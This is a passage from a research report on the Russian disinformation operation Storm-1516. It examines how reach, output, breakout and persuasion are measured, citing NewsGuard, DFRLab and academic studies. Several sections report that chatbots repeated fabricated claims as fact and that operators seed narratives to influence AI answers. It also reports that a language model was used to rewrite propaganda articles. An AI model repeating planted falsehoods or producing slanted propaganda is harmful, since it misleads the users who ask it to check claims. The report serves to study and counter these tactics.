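The ranking also depends on whether the compiler counts views or engagement. A story that Pashinyan's wife was dating a Muslim man had 7 million views, less than a third of the territory story's total. But it had the most engagement of all 15 stories, with 27,258 likes, replies and other reactions. It averaged 751 reactions per post, compared with 434 for the territory story, and drew one reaction for every 257 views, compared with one for about every 850 across the whole sample.

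DFRLab also found that campaigns with more verified accounts, which X favours in its rankings, did not consistently get more views. The share of verified accounts was 59 percent in a campaign about recognition of the Armenian genocide and 30 percent in one about the resettlement of 250,000 refugees, yet the refugee story had more views (15.86 million against 12.87 million). The sample is small, and the comparison doesn't consider how many followers the verified accounts had, though one very large account could matter more than dozens of small ones.

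### What a share of the conversation measures

Some researchers measure a claim's share of conversation, which is the percentage of posts on a subject, in a set period, that mention the claim. The best-known figure for Storm-1516 comes from Clemson's Media Forensics Hub and concerns a supposedly murdered Egyptian journalist.

In August 2023, a fictitious journalist named Mohammed al-Alawi alleged that Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a $5 million property in an Egyptian seaside resort. In December, a man posing as his brother claimed that Ukrainian intelligence had killed him for exposing the purchase. Egyptian newspapers, probably paid to do so, reported the alleged murder, and Egypt's interior ministry denied it. Clemson's researchers found that the story accounted for 35 percent of posts naming Zelensky over 48 hours.

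That is a remarkable share for a story about an invented person, but it lasted only two days. If people posted about Zelensky at a constant rate for a month and the murder story disappeared after those 48 hours, its share for the month would be 2.3 percent. Both percentages would be correct, so a writer who left out the period could make the same story look dominant or marginal.

The percentage is also hard to interpret without the total number of posts. A claim with 35 percent of 20,000 posts would appear in 7,000 of them, while one with 5 percent of a million posts would appear in 50,000. On a quiet day, a modest number of posts is enough for a high share. As a hypothetical example, if ordinary users had written 20,000 posts about Zelensky in those 48 hours, the operators would have needed about 10,800 of their own to reach 35 percent. The busiest account in DFRLab's Armenian study published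 more than 325 posts a day, and seventeen accounts posting at that pace could have produced enough. If ordinary users had written 200,000 posts, the operators would have needed ten times as many accounts.

The Cartier story about Zelensky's wife "briefly" made up 11 percent of the online conversation about the Zelenskys, according to the summary of Bloomberg's podcast *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters*. The summary gives neither the length of the period nor the number of posts. The subject is also broader than for the murder story, since it includes posts about Olena Zelenska that don't name her husband. The percentages therefore don't show that the murder story was three times as successful as the Cartier story.

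Share of conversation has one advantage over total views, because it accounts for how much is being posted about a subject. Ten thousand posts about Zelensky would be a small share on the day of a major summit, but they could crowd out other news in a quiet week. However, the measure counts a post that nobody saw the same as one that millions saw. A claim can therefore dominate the posts on a subject even if most people who read about that subject never see it.

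### The fakes nobody finds

All these figures describe fakes that researchers noticed. Huet, Sadeghi and Labbe introduce their five French stories as claims "that have gone viral", so the stories were included partly for their popularity. Their average of 11.2 million views therefore can't be used to estimate how the operators' typical story about France performed.

Attribution also favours successful stories, because researchers often recognise a Storm-1516 story by the known accounts that amplify it. If the operators upload a video to a throwaway account and nobody shares it, there may be nothing to connect it with the operation, and journalists have little reason to investigate. Failures like this are then missing from the statistics.

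Missing the stories that few people saw distorts the average views per story far more than the total. If the operators had released another 18 stories about France and Germany in the second half of 2025 that nobody found, each with 50,000 views, counting them would raise the total only from 147 million to 147.9 million. The average would fall by half, from about 8.2 million views per story to 4.1 million. Undetected stories could therefore make any statement about a typical Storm-1516 story misleading.

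Changes in monitoring can also produce an apparent trend. If NewsGuard had searched harder in the second half of 2025, it would have found more claims even if the operators had released no more than before. But a harder search would mostly find small stories, which would lower the average. The average held steady, which is modest evidence that output really rose.

DFRLab's total of 149.5 million views covers only 15 of 45 Armenian campaigns, and its researchers do not explain how they chose them. If those 15 were typical, all 45 campaigns together would have received almost 450 million views.

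### How many fakes does Storm-1516 produce?

Counts of output differ as much as counts of views, sometimes within one organisation. NewsGuard's December 2025 report gave 24 false claims by Storm-1516 for that year. Two months later, Huet and colleagues counted 56 for 2025: 30 about France and Germany, 25 about Ukraine and one about the United States. The smaller figure probably covers only claims about the war, so the difference may not reflect a rise in output.

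Teams also find different numbers of stories in nearly the same period. NewsGuard debunked 51 Storm-1516 claims between August 2023 and the spring of 2025, whereas VIGINUM had documented 77 by early March 2025. NewsGuard includes only claims it can prove false, which may explain part of the gap.

Counts that cover several Russian operations are even harder to compare. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation has identified 191 Russian information operations since the start of 2025, with at least 84.5 million views, according to Odessa Journal. That is about 442,000 views per operation, while NewsGuard's 34 claims averaged 8.1 million. The Ukrainian count includes many kinds of fake besides Storm-1516's, and the words "at least" indicate that some views are missing. The number 191 is also close to Bloomberg's total for Storm-1516, so the two are easy to confuse.

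Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian influence contractor, put the views of a single Storm-1516 story, about flats in Dubai's Burj Khalifa for Zelensky's mother, at about 86 million, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel's account of Bloomberg's reporting on the leak. That would be more than ten times NewsGuard's average per claim, and more than the Ukrainian centre's minimum for all 191 operations, though the centre's count may predate the Dubai story.

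The largest figure for output is also the least certain. The Ukrainian Week reported in June 2026 that Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center had recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated videos for Storm-1516 in the first quarter of the year. Bloomberg, as summarised by Meduza, found just over 190 stories in more than two and a half years. Both figures could be right, since one story can appear in several videos. But even if all 190 stories had come out in that quarter, each would have needed more than five different videos. At one story a day, a rate the operators approached only in late March, each would have needed about eleven.

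The Ukrainian Week also breaks these videos down by target in the same proportions that Meduza gives for Bloomberg's stories, so the article may have combined details from two different counts. *State of Narrative Attack* (2026), a report by AI Uniti, which sells analysis of such campaigns, repeats the figure of 1,000 videos and credits it to Microsoft. Neither the article nor the report names a Microsoft publication that contains the figure.

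An earlier Microsoft count makes the figure of a thousand videos in a quarter look high. According to Klepper's *Microsoft*, an article about the company's annual threat report, the company identified more than 200 cases in July 2025 in which foreign adversaries used AI to create fake content, more than double the number a year before. If that growth had continued, there would have been about 300 cases a month by early 2026 from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea together. A thousand videos in a quarter would mean more than 330 a month from Storm-1516 alone. The comparison does not rule the figure out, because growth could have accelerated and Microsoft may count several videos as one case.

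The supposed Microsoft figure may also come from a mix-up with another study. *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, April 2026) reported that the detection company Sensity AI had found more than 1,000 similar videos online, including a core set of 60 AI-manipulated ones. Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare*, which relays a statement by Ukraine's counter-disinformation centre, turned this into more than 1,000 synthetic videos. Sensity AI's *Targeted Cognitive Effects Across the Narrative Kill Chain* describes deepfakes aimed at Ukrainian troops, the Ukrainian public and Western opinion, but doesn't link them to Storm-1516. No evidence shows that the Microsoft figure began this way, but the example shows how quickly a count can change its meaning as people repeat it. Bloomberg's 190 stories are the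 better basis for estimates of Storm-1516's output.

### What data outsiders can get

Anyone can read the view count on a public X post, but compiling thousands of them by hand is impractical. X ended free access to its data interface for academic researchers in 2023. Researchers can now pay for the interface, which returns public posts with their displayed counts, or subscribe to a commercial monitoring service such as Meltwater, which DFRLab used. Paying for data makes the search faster and more complete, but X still shows figures on viewers and their countries only to the owner of each account.

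For more than 52 percent of the posts in DFRLab's sample, Meltwater could not identify a country. Of the 224 posts it could place, 118 came from the United States and only four from Russia. An account's stated location can be false, and an American account can have mostly foreign readers.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union law that sets duties for large platforms, gives researchers two other ways to get data. Under Article 40, researchers who meet certain conditions, such as independence from commercial interests, can ask a platform for publicly accessible data. The European Commission fined X in December 2025 partly for failing to provide this access. For data that is not public, researchers must apply to a national regulator, which checks the project and then sends the platform a formal request. For X, this is the Irish media regulator, because the company's European headquarters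 are in Dublin.

A successful request could in principle provide data missing from every total in this field, including how many different people saw a post, which countries they were in and what accounts X has since removed were doing. But the research has to concern systemic risks within the European Union. A study of how many Germans saw the Merz story would easily qualify. A request about Americans who saw the fake story about Tim Walz, or Armenians who saw the ones about Pashinyan, would be harder to justify.

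Data from X would not cover conversations in private groups on other services, screenshots that people send each other, or claims that people come across through chatbots. In April 2025, NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots about the supposed affair between Macron and the activist's brother, and five repeated it as fact. No one knows how many users received similar answers, and the 14.6 million views that NewsGuard counted for the story do not include those answers.

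## Did the fakes spread beyond the accounts set up or paid to push them?

Some of the fakes spread beyond these accounts. Within weeks of the first video about Zelensky's supposed yachts, members of the US Congress repeated the accusation. The story about Macron and Epstein spread widely on X, but NewsGuard's report on it names no politician or established news outlet that passed it on as true.

Breakout can matter more than views because the accusation then comes from someone new. People who follow Johnny Midnight have seen dozens of these stories, and many presumably agree already. A senator who repeats one reaches people who have never heard of that account and who may trust him. His supporters could keep repeating the story even if X suspended every account the operators control. Some people who pick up a claim also make decisions themselves, such as whether to vote for military aid.

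Breakout is hard to recognise because outsiders rarely know who is being paid. AlphaFox78 looked like an ordinary American user until he admitted taking $100 for a post. Hock writes that the campaign relies on a network of influencers, some of whom give it considerable reach. In *Storm-1516 and R-FBI*, Smirnova, Schwarz and Nazari (2025) found that real activists and pseudonymous accounts in Germany shared the fakes soon after publication, but could not determine whether anyone had paid them. Their posts count as breakout rather than amplification only if nobody did. The firmest evidence therefore comes from politicians and news organisations, who have their own reasons to speak.

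### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, proposed a way to rank such cases in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). Its six categories depend on how many platforms and communities an operation reaches and on who repeats its material. In the University of Michigan's online lesson *Measuring Impact of Disinformation Campaigns*, he explains why engagement figures are a poor measure of impact. He suggests asking where a story is spreading and who is picking it up, the two questions on which the scale is based.

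| Category | How far the operation has spread | What moves it up |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A second platform or a second community |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Several communities on several platforms |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Four | Mainstream media | A celebrity, candidate or other prominent person amplifies it |
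| Five | Prominent people | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |
| Six | Concrete action or a call for violence | – |

An operation can skip categories on the Breakout Scale. A politician may repeat a story that no newspaper has covered, and a call for violence puts an operation in Category Six however few people saw it. Analysts can apply the scale within hours, using only public posts. As Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) explains, they don't have to measure whether anyone's behaviour changed, so a high category doesn't prove that an operation persuaded anyone.

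OpenAI still uses the scale for the operations it finds on ChatGPT. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) put Chinese-origin posts about data centres and tariffs in Category One, because they stayed on one platform and most got little or no observable engagement. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) placed a different Russian campaign, built around a supposed think tank in Israel, at the lower end of Category Three. Its typical posts got few views, but it used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real people. Views count for little in the rating, so a story with 20 million views on X alone could rank below that campaign.

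The scale suits operations that want publicity, such as Storm-1516. It works less well for operations that build relationships with small groups, as *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out. The paper quotes a similar warning from the AI company Anthropic, which in April 2025 had found an operation running fake personas for paying clients. It also proposes counting what people learn from conversations with AI systems, which the six categories leave out.

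Nimmo designed the scale for whole operations, but Storm-1516 releases its stories one at a time. If one story out of 190 reaches a senator, the whole operation is in Category Five, even if the other 189 didn't spread. Rating each story separately is more informative, so each of the three cases below has its own rating.

### The yachts

In November 2023 a YouTube channel under the name Shahzad Nasir published its only video. The speaker said he had obtained sales agreements proving that Zelensky had bought two yachts through proxies, according to News Center Maine. The next day DC Weekly ran the story with photographs of the yachts, Lucky Me and My Legacy, and the supposed contracts, the Ukrainian outlet USM reported. The Islander, another online publication, also ran it. The yachts' brokers said neither had been sold. DW found that one X post making the claim that month got more than 4 million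 views, more than the March 2026 post about Zelensky and Epstein.

The claim then reached Congress. Greene wrote on X that anyone who voted for money for Ukraine was funding the most corrupt foreign war scheme in American history. While discussing the budget, Vance said some people would cut social benefits and push grandparents into poverty so that Zelensky's ministers could buy bigger yachts. Mind.ua's *Russian propaganda spread the fake that Zelenskyy had bought two yachts* reports both statements. Vance spoke as if his listeners already knew about the yachts, so anyone who didn't would have heard the accusation without a name, a price or a document to check.

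Zelensky also had to deal in person with the yacht claim, which came from a fabricated video on a channel with no other content. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who took part in the debate over aid, told reporters that the claim came up when Zelensky met members of Congress in Washington in mid-December, according to Raw Story's *Zelensky had to smack down debunked conspiracy theories at Capitol Hill meeting*.

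This is a clear Category Five. Category Six requires the story to have triggered the action. The leaders of both chambers did say around the same time that further aid would have to wait until the new year, but some members of Congress opposed more aid regardless of the story.

### Macron and Epstein

The story about Macron appeared on 4 February 2026 on France-Soir.net, a newly registered domain that imitated the real site FranceSoir.fr. According to the article, the US Justice Department had released emails from May 2017 between Epstein and the late French modelling agent Jean-Luc Brunel. The emails supposedly said that Macron liked young boys and often visited Epstein's home in Paris. The department did release hundreds of emails between the two men, but Huet and colleagues found no mention of Macron in them. The operators credited the article to Victor Cousin, a reporter at Le Parisien,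 who told NewsGuard that he had not written it.

Until mid-2025 the operators mostly used invented local news sites, but since July 2025 they have repeatedly cloned real news outlets' sites. FranceSoir was a shrewd choice for this story because it is an anti-establishment site that, according to NewsGuard, often publishes false material. Its regular readers would find such an article less surprising there than in Le Monde. The operators copy an outlet's name and logo without its help, so a story's appearance on a fake FranceSoir site is no more evidence of spread than its appearance on any other site they own.

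The 38,000 posts and 20.4 million views were all on X. The story belongs in Category Two if the posts reached several communities there, which seems likely with so many views. It would be in Category Three if it also reached varied audiences on other platforms. The number of views doesn't itself determine either rating.

The French foreign ministry rebutted the story through @FrenchResponse, an X account it set up to answer foreign disinformation. A "policy response" would put the story in Category Six, but it makes more sense to keep that category for cases in which a government changes what it does, and to treat a denial as a sign that officials noticed the story. If denials counted as policy responses, the fake about Merz and the injured airport worker would also belong in Category Six, because the chancellor's press office called it "fictitious and completely unfounded" when NewsGuard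 asked. Fact-checkers could then move any story into the top category just by requesting a comment.

### The Baltic states

Little can be said about whether the four fakes about the Baltic states from the summer of 2026 spread beyond the accounts that pushed them, because only the start of each story is clear. According to DFRLab, @ROYALMRBADNEWS and @camaradamachado, two accounts with ties to Storm-1516, published some of the earliest posts it could identify. The fakes were apparently meant to make people abroad doubt that the Baltic states could defend themselves and support Ukraine.

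That is good evidence that the network was involved from early on, and it puts the fakes at least in Category One. It doesn't show that the stories stayed inside the network, but to rate them higher, an analyst would have to find people with no ties to the network repeating them. A repost from an unfamiliar account isn't enough, because the operators often pay for posts.

The subject of the fakes makes such people harder to find. Many Europeans were worried about a Russian attack on a NATO country that August, and on the 25th the director of the CIA reportedly went to Moscow to warn against one. Someone who wrote that week that the Baltic states were defenceless may have seen a fake, or may just have been reading the news. The yacht story was much easier to trace, because anyone who mentions Zelensky's yachts has almost certainly heard the story, directly or second-hand. Researchers probably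 miss more breakouts when a fake exaggerates a common fear than when it contains an odd, specific detail.

### A breakout with few views

Fakes that spread beyond the accounts set up or paid to push them don't always reach a large audience. Before the German election of February 2025, Stephan Protschka, a member of parliament for the far-right party AfD, shared a fake from the Prigozhin-linked Foundation to Battle Injustice. According to the story, the Greens and Ukraine were recruiting young people and migrants to commit crimes and blame them on the AfD. Smirnova and colleagues counted 5,400 views on X and 498 on Telegram, and 230 shares on Facebook, some of them by AfD district associations. An AfD group in a Hamburg district shared a video by the same foundation and got 391 views.

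In the same campaign, a TikTok account named Jens Menke posted four videos with material from Storm-1516 and the foundation. Together they drew 3.9 million views, more than 600 times as many as Protschka's posts on X and Telegram, and one video accounted for 1.7 million. Nothing suggests that Menke was prominent or even a real person. The account's other posts, mostly screen recordings of articles from the Russian state broadcaster RT, got few views, so the researchers wondered whether someone had artificially boosted the four videos.

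Nimmo's scale gives Protschka's post more weight because he holds office. That is partly justified, since it showed AfD supporters that a member of parliament considered the story credible, and local party branches passed it on. But the post got only a few thousand views, and a backbencher with a small following has far less reach than a senator whose remarks make national news. The scale puts both in the same category, so a rating should always come with an audience figure.

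### From X to other platforms

Storm-1516's stories appear mainly on X, but also on TikTok, Telegram, Facebook and Instagram, according to Meduza. The best timing data comes from a fake story in October 2025 that Zelensky had bought the Pathfinder Ranches in Wyoming for $79 million through an offshore company. Alethea, which sells monitoring software, reconstructed the story's first hours in its case study *Storm-1516*.

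| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 October | Someone registered a domain imitating the ranch's real estate agent |
| 27 October, 11:42 (US Central Time) | @Its_the_Dr, an account with earlier links to Storm-1516, posted the video on X |
| 13:20 | @MrPotatoHeadUSA posted it too, and 11 more posts and reposts followed |
| 15:03 | The story appeared on a second platform |

The story took three hours and 21 minutes to spread beyond X. By 30 October Alethea had collected 3,538 items about it from ten social media platforms and eight news sources, with links to videos on YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and elsewhere.

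The story's quick appearance on a second platform isn't evidence of breakout, because the case study doesn't name the platform or say who posted there, and the operators could have posted the video on both platforms themselves. Alethea could detect the story only on platforms it monitored, so the real interval may have been shorter. The six days between the domain's registration and the first post may be more useful to defenders, since someone watching for imitations of well-known companies and newspapers could in principle have found the fake site before anyone saw the story.

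Other stories moved in a different order. The video about Macron's supposed affair with the brother of an AIDS activist appeared on YouTube on 28 March 2025. A day later the story was on two West African news sites, SeneNews and ActuCameroun. By 1 April it had reached the Pravda network, a group of about 150 anonymous websites run from Moscow that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. It may have spread that far without any independent person repeating it.

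In the months before the German election, Telegram users posted links to Storm-1516's German sites 692 times in 395 channels and groups, and the messages drew 4.7 million views. A third of the links led to a false accusation of abuse against Robert Habeck, the Greens' candidate for chancellor. Smirnova and colleagues describe the channels and groups as right-wing extremist and conspiratorial. Many of their members probably hold similar views and follow several of these channels and groups. On Nimmo's scale, all 395 count as one community because they have the same kind of audience.

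### When chatbots repeat the claims

People who never see the posts can still get a fake story from a chatbot. The operators know this, and Dougan told a conference in Moscow in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

In the April 2025 test, Huet and colleagues asked 11 leading chatbots whether Réaulf Fleming, the supposed activist, had said that his brother had an affair with Macron and died of AIDS. Five (45 percent) repeated the story and six rejected it. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, answered yes and added details about the brother's life. You.com answered that there was no evidence of any such statement. Some of the chatbots cited SeneNews and ActuCameroun, which suggests that a story a small news site was paid or persuaded to run can still spread through chatbots long after people have stopped reading it on the site.

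NewsGuard asked Le Chat what Fleming had said, not whether the affair had happened. Le Chat answered that Fleming "has claimed" there was an affair. That is false, since nothing shows that he is the man in the video, but it is a smaller error than stating the affair as fact. The difference may be slight for the user, because either answer makes it seem that a real, named witness has accused the president.

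The rate is also very rough because it comes from one question about one story, and a single chatbot answering differently would move it by nine points. NewsGuard had earlier tested a wider set of claims linked to Storm-1516 and found that the leading chatbots repeated them 32 percent of the time. Both figures are for chatbots from April 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the much more capable models people use now.

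Chatbots did better in October 2025, when X users asked Grok and Perplexity about the Wyoming ranch within hours of the first post. Their answers cast doubt on the story and hinted that it resembled earlier influence operations. This was not a controlled test, and two chatbots are a small sample. Results may vary because a chatbot that searches the web for a new and obscure claim may find only the pages the operators planted. By October 2025, fact-checkers had rejected at least 13 stories about property deals by Zelensky, so there was plenty of other material to find.

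A chatbot that repeats a fake doesn't fit well into any of Nimmo's categories. Nobody pays it to spread the story, so it is outside the network in that sense, but it answers only people who ask. Those people have usually heard something already and want to know whether it is true, so a wrong answer could do more damage than another post in a feed. The number of people who received a wrong answer is unknown.

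### Do rebuttals widen the audience?

A fact-check has to describe the false claim, so it can introduce the claim to people who had never heard it. How many people learn of the claim this way depends on how many had already seen the fake and how many see the fact-check. If 5,000 people have seen a fake and a broadcaster's fact-check reaches a million, nearly all of that million will first hear the claim from the broadcaster. If 10 million people have seen the fake, far more of the fact-check's audience will already know the claim and can use the correction.

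The case for not reporting on fakes is best documented for Matryoshka, the Russian campaign also known as Operation Overload. Its accounts have no lasting audience, so they tag or message journalists and researchers and ask them to verify its fakes. Because a fact-check is a success for the campaign, *Stimmen aus Moskau* (2025), an analysis of Russian operations before the German election by the security company Recorded Future, advises newsrooms to limit their engagement with Matryoshka. It adds that coverage may amplify the fakes if it doesn't expose the tactics behind them.

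Storm-1516 depends less on journalists because it has Johnny Midnight, a large group of other influencers and hundreds of websites that keep posting whether or not anyone responds. When the press ignores a story, it loses some attention but still spreads.

Governments tend to prefer a quick denial even when the danger seems small. Firstpost's *‘Storm-1516’* reports that in February 2025 the German interior ministry said fake videos about the election did not have a "wide reach", yet promised to keep refuting such claims promptly. If the ministry was right about the reach, more people may have learned of the videos from its statement than from the operators. It still had a reason to speak, because voters who believe that ballots are being tampered with need an answer before election day.

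The yacht story is the best argument for checking claims quickly, though an inconclusive one. The earliest check listed by Swann, a reporter for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, dates from 1 December 2023, when the story had been online for more than a week. Others followed on 4 and 6 December, so Zelensky could point to several when he met members of Congress. The claim still came up in the meeting, and PolitiFact was still dealing with it in February 2024. An earlier check might have made Greene and Vance more careful, or it might have made no difference, since anyone could have found both yachts still advertised for sale with a simple search.

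Macron's case doesn't show whether the foreign ministry's rebuttal helped. NewsGuard gives only the story's total views, not how many came before and after the rebuttal. Even a jump in views afterwards would be hard to interpret, because officials tend to respond when a story is already growing fast. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar fakes that officials did and did not answer, ideally at the same stage of their spread.

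Until someone does that, breakout is a reasonable threshold for rebutting a fake publicly. A public rebuttal of the Hamburg video, which had 391 views, would have helped the operators. Once a senator repeats a story, his audience has heard it, and staying quiet does little to contain it. Chatbots are a reason to publish a short, factual page on a fact-checker's site earlier, even if nobody promotes the page. Few people will read it, but chatbots will be able to find it as well as the fake.

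Organisations whose names the operators steal can also try to get the fakes taken down and report on them. In October 2026 the operators cloned the website of Euromaidan Press to blame Ukraine for a Russian strike on the city of Kramatorsk. The outlet got the fake taken down, according to *A Russian disinformation campaign cloned Euromaidan Press to blame Ukraine* (Shandra, 2026). The article's headline describes the trick and calls the attack "Russia's own strike", so even people who read no further learn who was responsible.

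## Do people who see such fakes believe them or change their views?

Some people do, at least briefly, when researchers show them a fake in an experiment. Outside experiments, two studies of an earlier Russian campaign on Twitter (now X) found no measurable change in people's average views. The closest evidence on Storm-1516 itself concerns written articles, though the operation is better known for its videos.

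A fake can affect people in four ways. Someone who watches the video about Zelensky's yachts may believe that he owns them, like him less, turn against aid to Ukraine, or trust the news less in general. Any of these can happen without the others. A viewer may disbelieve the yacht story but still think a little worse of Zelensky, or believe it and still want to arm Ukraine. The persuasion effect (the difference that seeing a message makes) can therefore be large for one outcome and zero for another.

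### What AI changed at DC Weekly

DC Weekly, the fake American news site that ran the Cartier and yacht stories, copied articles from other sites almost word for word until 20 September 2023, when its operators began using a language model to rewrite them. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site before and after the switch, using the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023. The date of the switch is clear because one of the first rewritten articles contained a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other leftover notes show that the operators had asked for a cynical tone about NATO and a slant in favour of Republicans. The model also scored source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

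After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared against the busier period before that drop to avoid exaggerating the increase. They can't rule out that something else, such as the budget, changed at the same time.

They also measured how varied the articles were, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

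Here pᵢ is the share of an article that belongs to topic i, out of 28 topics found with a statistical model. An article about a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as an article mixes more topics. The average rose about 55 percent, from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, but not that the site as a whole covered more. The site did start drawing on a wider range of sources, and it wrote more about crime and guns.

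Wack and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults, balanced by age, gender and party, to test whether the rewritten articles were effective propaganda. They randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with an article's main point and how credible the website seemed.

Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The copied articles did slightly better than the rewritten ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reported p-value (0.513) implies a margin of error of roughly 0.036 either way. AI thus let the operators publish far more without a noticeable loss of quality, but it did not make the average article more convincing.

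That result agrees with an earlier experiment described by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. The earlier experiment used 8,221 American respondents to compare six real articles from covert propaganda campaigns, probably Russian or Iranian, with AI-written versions. Wack and colleagues largely copied its measure of persuasion and read both experiments as showing that AI-written propaganda is about as persuasive as the older kind.

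The DC Weekly comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language model, because the operators also changed their sources when they adopted it. They had mostly copied The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT, but then switched mainly to Fox News and Russian state media. The model's rewriting could have made articles less persuasive while better sources made them more so, leaving no change in the survey results.

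The survey is also weak evidence about the yacht story, because invented stories were only a small part of what DC Weekly published. Participants read the articles for a study and answered right afterwards, whereas most people who see a link on X never open it. Their agreement with an article's main point could reflect a belief about facts, a view on policy, or both, and it doesn't show whether they came to like Zelensky less or trust other news less.

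### Two studies of Russia's earlier campaign on Twitter

Prigozhin's Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts that posed as ordinary Americans and argued about immigration, race and guns. Researchers could study the effects of these accounts better than those of Storm-1516 because Twitter identified the accounts and shared the data.

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, asking them the same questions in October and November 2017. They also checked who had interacted with the agency's accounts, for example by liking or reposting their tweets, following them, or following someone who mentioned them. About 19 percent had done so at some point. The main test excluded everyone who had interacted with the accounts before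 the first survey, so it compared 44 people who first did so between the surveys with 1,106 who had no contact.

Bail and colleagues looked at six outcomes: two measures of hostility to the other party, two of political opinion and two of behaviour on Twitter. Contact with the Russian accounts had no significant effect on any of them, and all six 95 percent intervals included zero. But 44 people is a small group. A simple comparison of two groups this size has a 95 percent margin of error, in standard deviations, of about

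1.96 × √(1/44 + 1/1,106) ≈ 0.30

The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. Someone at the median who moves up by 0.3 standard deviations ends up at about the 62nd percentile. The researchers used a more complex model, so their margins may differ, but a study this small could easily miss a modest effect.

They therefore ran a second test over a longer period, from February 2016 to April 2018, with 213 people who had some contact with the Russian accounts and 67 who had it at least three times. The only suitable question for that period asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. They again found no significant effect, even among those with repeated contact. The people most likely to interact with the Russian accounts were those who followed mainly politicians and commentators from their own side. Even for those who did interact with the accounts,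 these interactions made up on average 0.1 percent of their likes, mentions and reposts.

The second study, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), covers the 2016 election campaign. The researchers surveyed 1,496 Americans in several rounds and collected the posts from every account these people followed. From this they could tell which Russian posts could have appeared in each person's feed over eight months, but not which ones the person saw.

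One percent of the participants, about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of these potential exposures. Based on the totals Eady and colleagues give, those 15 people had an average of about 31,600 Russian posts each in their feeds, compared with about 137 for everyone else. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. One percent of the Russian accounts produced 89 percent of the posts that appeared in people's feeds.

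Posts from news media and politicians also far outnumbered the Russian posts. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant's feed had about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their general ideology or how far apart they thought the candidates were. The average relationships were about 0.05 standard deviations for people's own positions and 0.06 for the perceived distance between the candidates. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is stronger evidence than a non-significant result alone. Exposure was associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in votes for Trump, with a 90 percent interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of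 0.78.

Neither study was an experiment. People who follow partisan accounts differ in many ways from those who don't, and comparing each person's answers over time removes only some of those differences. Some evidence also points the other way. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper reporting that Twitter users changed how often they tweeted and in what tone after the agency's automated accounts contacted them. That finding is only a correlation, and a change in how people tweet doesn't show that their views changed.

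### What an average of zero can hide

An average effect near zero can hide a large effect on a few people. If a fake shifted the views of one viewer in a hundred by one standard deviation and didn't affect the other 99, the average shift would be 0.01 standard deviations, far too small for either study to detect. Opposite effects can also cancel out, for example if a crude attack on a politician puts off some of his supporters and makes others defend him more firmly.

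The margin of error allows for a net shift towards Trump of up to 0.78 percentage points, or about 12 voters in the sample of 1,496 people. Because most exposures were among committed Republicans, the study is weak evidence of how undecided voters would have reacted if they had seen as much. Eady and colleagues warn that the relationship could have been different if the posts had reached other people.

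Storm-1516's effect on a few people may matter most. If the yacht story influenced even two or three of the members of Congress deciding on military aid, a survey of ordinary users would not show it.

The operation also differs from the agency's old campaign in how its posts can reach users, which weakens the comparison. Eady and colleagues counted only posts and reposts from accounts that participants followed. X now also recommends posts by strangers and favours paying accounts. This could spread fakes to less partisan users or send more of them to people who already respond to such material, but only X has the data to show which.

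Storm-1516 also pays real influencers, whose followers may trust them more than they would an unknown account. This partly resembles how foreign influence material spread in 2016. By election day that year, 75 to 80 percent of exposures to foreign influence accounts came through reposts, mainly by ordinary users, so many people were already getting the material from someone they had chosen to follow.

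The content has changed more. The agency mostly posted short comments on divisive issues, whereas Storm-1516's videos accuse a named person of a specific offence. Eady and colleagues did not study images or videos separately. Neither study measured whether people believed a particular false story, which is the main question about the yacht claims.

### When viewers know that a video is fake

Experiments with deepfakes suggest that it is easier to make people dislike the target than to make them believe the claim. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American video appeared to show Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one appeared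 to show the Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma giving an extreme speech against immigrants.

Most viewers were suspicious of the fakes and rated them much less believable than real speeches. They still liked both politicians less afterwards. Ratings fell most among the politicians' supporters, partly because opponents had already rated them low. Views on the issues did not change. For example, Americans who watched the Pelosi video were no more favourable to the riot. Seeing the video twice lowered opinions of Pelosi further but did not make the video more believable.

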